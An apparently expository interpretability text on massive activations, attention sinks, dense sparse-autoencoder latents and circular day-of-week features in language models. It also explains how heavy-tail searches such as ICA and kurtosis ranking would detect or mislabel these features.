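Massive activations are larger than the values in outlier dimensions but occur at very few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports at most four among the about 40,000 values in a layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,000, which is about 10,000 times the median. All four were in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. Neither coordinate was among the model's ten outlier dimensions.

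These two coordinates have such high kurtosis over tokens that a ranking by kurtosis would put them near the top. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a coordinate that is very large at one or two tokens and close to zero elsewhere has an excess kurtosis between about 2,000 and 4,100, compared with 298 for GPT-2's ICA component for the word "after".

Massive activations depend mostly on a token's position, not its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested almost every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In each of seven models, more than 98% of them produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so later. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, so the attention step applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This pushes the activation towards one direction, which an early feed-forward block then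 amplifies enormously. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced the effect to a single layer in each model they examined. After that layer, the first token's activation pointed in nearly the same direction regardless of the text.

Row normalisation shortens these activations but leaves them pointing the same way, so they can still form a rare, heavy-tailed component.

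Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them in LLaMA2-7B. Setting the four massive activations to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, while setting four values of ordinary size to zero had no effect. But replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts left accuracy unchanged. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, but not on how they vary from one text to another.

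Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models and found that the damage varies greatly. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of them.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
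| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break, but replacing the values with their averages was harmless in all five models.

A likely function is to give attention heads a place to put excess attention. A head's attention to all earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of them is relevant. Many heads therefore attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output for the start marker was about 19 times smaller than its average output for other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the marker produces very little output.

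A trained LLaMA model collapses without its massive activations because it has learned to rely on them, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that a model trained differently can predict text well without them. They trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed how they normalise activations. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. An extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and perplexity to 9.8. Another variant reduced the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks remained common in both variants.

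Reducing their influence may even help. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates that carry the fixed direction into the attention step of a fine-tuned Qwen model. Without further training, the model's scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

Most massive activations occur at the first token of the text, so the label "first token of the text" would predict new cases very well. But it would poorly describe what these activations do, because removing them from a model that relies on them damages its predictions throughout the text.

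### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some SAE latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, so a search for heavy tails would rank them far below a latent for any rare word. Some researchers have treated these dense latents as training artefacts and tried to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents reflect something in the model's activations. They took the dense latents of an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace these latents span from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents reappeared. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. Dense latents therefore do reflect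 something in the activations, although this doesn't show that each one is meaningful.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies both ways. Removing the negative values can also make a direction look heavy-tailed when it isn't. Gaussian values have an excess kurtosis of zero, but a latent that sets the negative ones to zero has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4.

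Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified six types of dense latent:

| Type | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Changing the latent changes what the model writes |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the next-token prediction is | Removing the latent changes that uncertainty |
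| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts activity with a score of about 0.8 (chance is 0.5) |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Close alignment with that direction, but no clear meaning |

A person would easily recognise position, first letters and word classes. Tracking position at every token is also useful to the model, because the chance of a full stop, for example, depends on how long the sentence already is.

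The context-binding latents are harder to name. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and used a second model to judge which topic the resulting text matched. The answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% with examples from other texts. The latents may therefore have a consistent function, marking whichever topic is active, but no fixed topic. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues note that the latents could still represent some general property that is hard to describe.

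Nullspace latents lie mainly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. They made up 40% of the dense latents in layer 25. Removing some of them changed how evenly the model spread probability over possible tokens. The effect was much smaller when Sun, Stolfo and colleagues held the final normalisation step fixed, so the latents seem to work through that step. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, describes neurons that regulate confidence through the same step. Reading the passages where such a latent is active would probably not reveal this function.

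The six types cover less than half of the dense latents, and the analysis focused on one model. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy blends of sparse features. Others may span the right subspace without pointing along the model's own features, since dense features are often active together and many different sets of axes can reconstruct them. The results show that some useful directions are dense, but they don't show that most dense directions are meaningful.

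### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. Their definition excludes a plane if some rotation splits it into two independent features, or into two features that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent features, and two breeds of dog could be features that are never active together.

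They found candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The GPT-2 circles also scored among the highest on numerical tests of whether a plane can be split.

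Engels and colleagues then studied tasks that require counting around the circle, such as working out which day comes four days after Friday. They intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that both models use them to do this arithmetic. This strongly supports the circle of weekdays as a meaningful feature, because changing it affects arithmetic with weekdays.

A simple model shows what a search for heavy tails would find. Suppose day names make up a fraction p of all tokens, and the seven days are equally common. Place them at equal spacing on a circle of radius 1, and give every other token the value zero. Take any direction in the plane of the circle. The value y for a day is the cosine of the angle between that day and the direction. The average over the seven days is 0 for y, 1/2 for y² and 3/8 for y⁴, whatever the direction. Over all tokens, then,

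E[y²] = p/2 and E[y⁴] = 3p/8

κ = (3p/8)/(p/2)² − 3 = 1.5/p − 3

If one token in 1,000 names a day, every direction in the plane has an excess kurtosis of 1,497. Tilting a direction 45 degrees out of the plane, towards independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, cuts this to a quarter, or about 374. Kurtosis can therefore be used to identify the plane, but not a particular axis within it. Skewness doesn't help, because it is zero in every direction in the plane. For seven equally spaced points, all the average powers up to the sixth are the same in every direction in the plane, so an algorithm that uses only the third and fourth can't distinguish one axis from another.

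ICA would still return two perpendicular axes. One might point at Monday, which would have a value of 1. Tuesday and Sunday would have 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Someone who looked only at the largest values might call it the Monday direction, but an axis that pointed at Thursday would fit the data equally well. Some days are more common than others in real text, which could make one axis score slightly higher, but that axis would reflect how often people write about each day, not the structure of the week.

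An SAE's thresholds let it isolate a single day, which a plain projection can't do. A latent that points at Monday and ignores values below 0.7 is active only on Monday. Seven such latents, one for each day, would each be very sparse and easy to label correctly, but the labels would leave out the order of the days, which the models' arithmetic requires.
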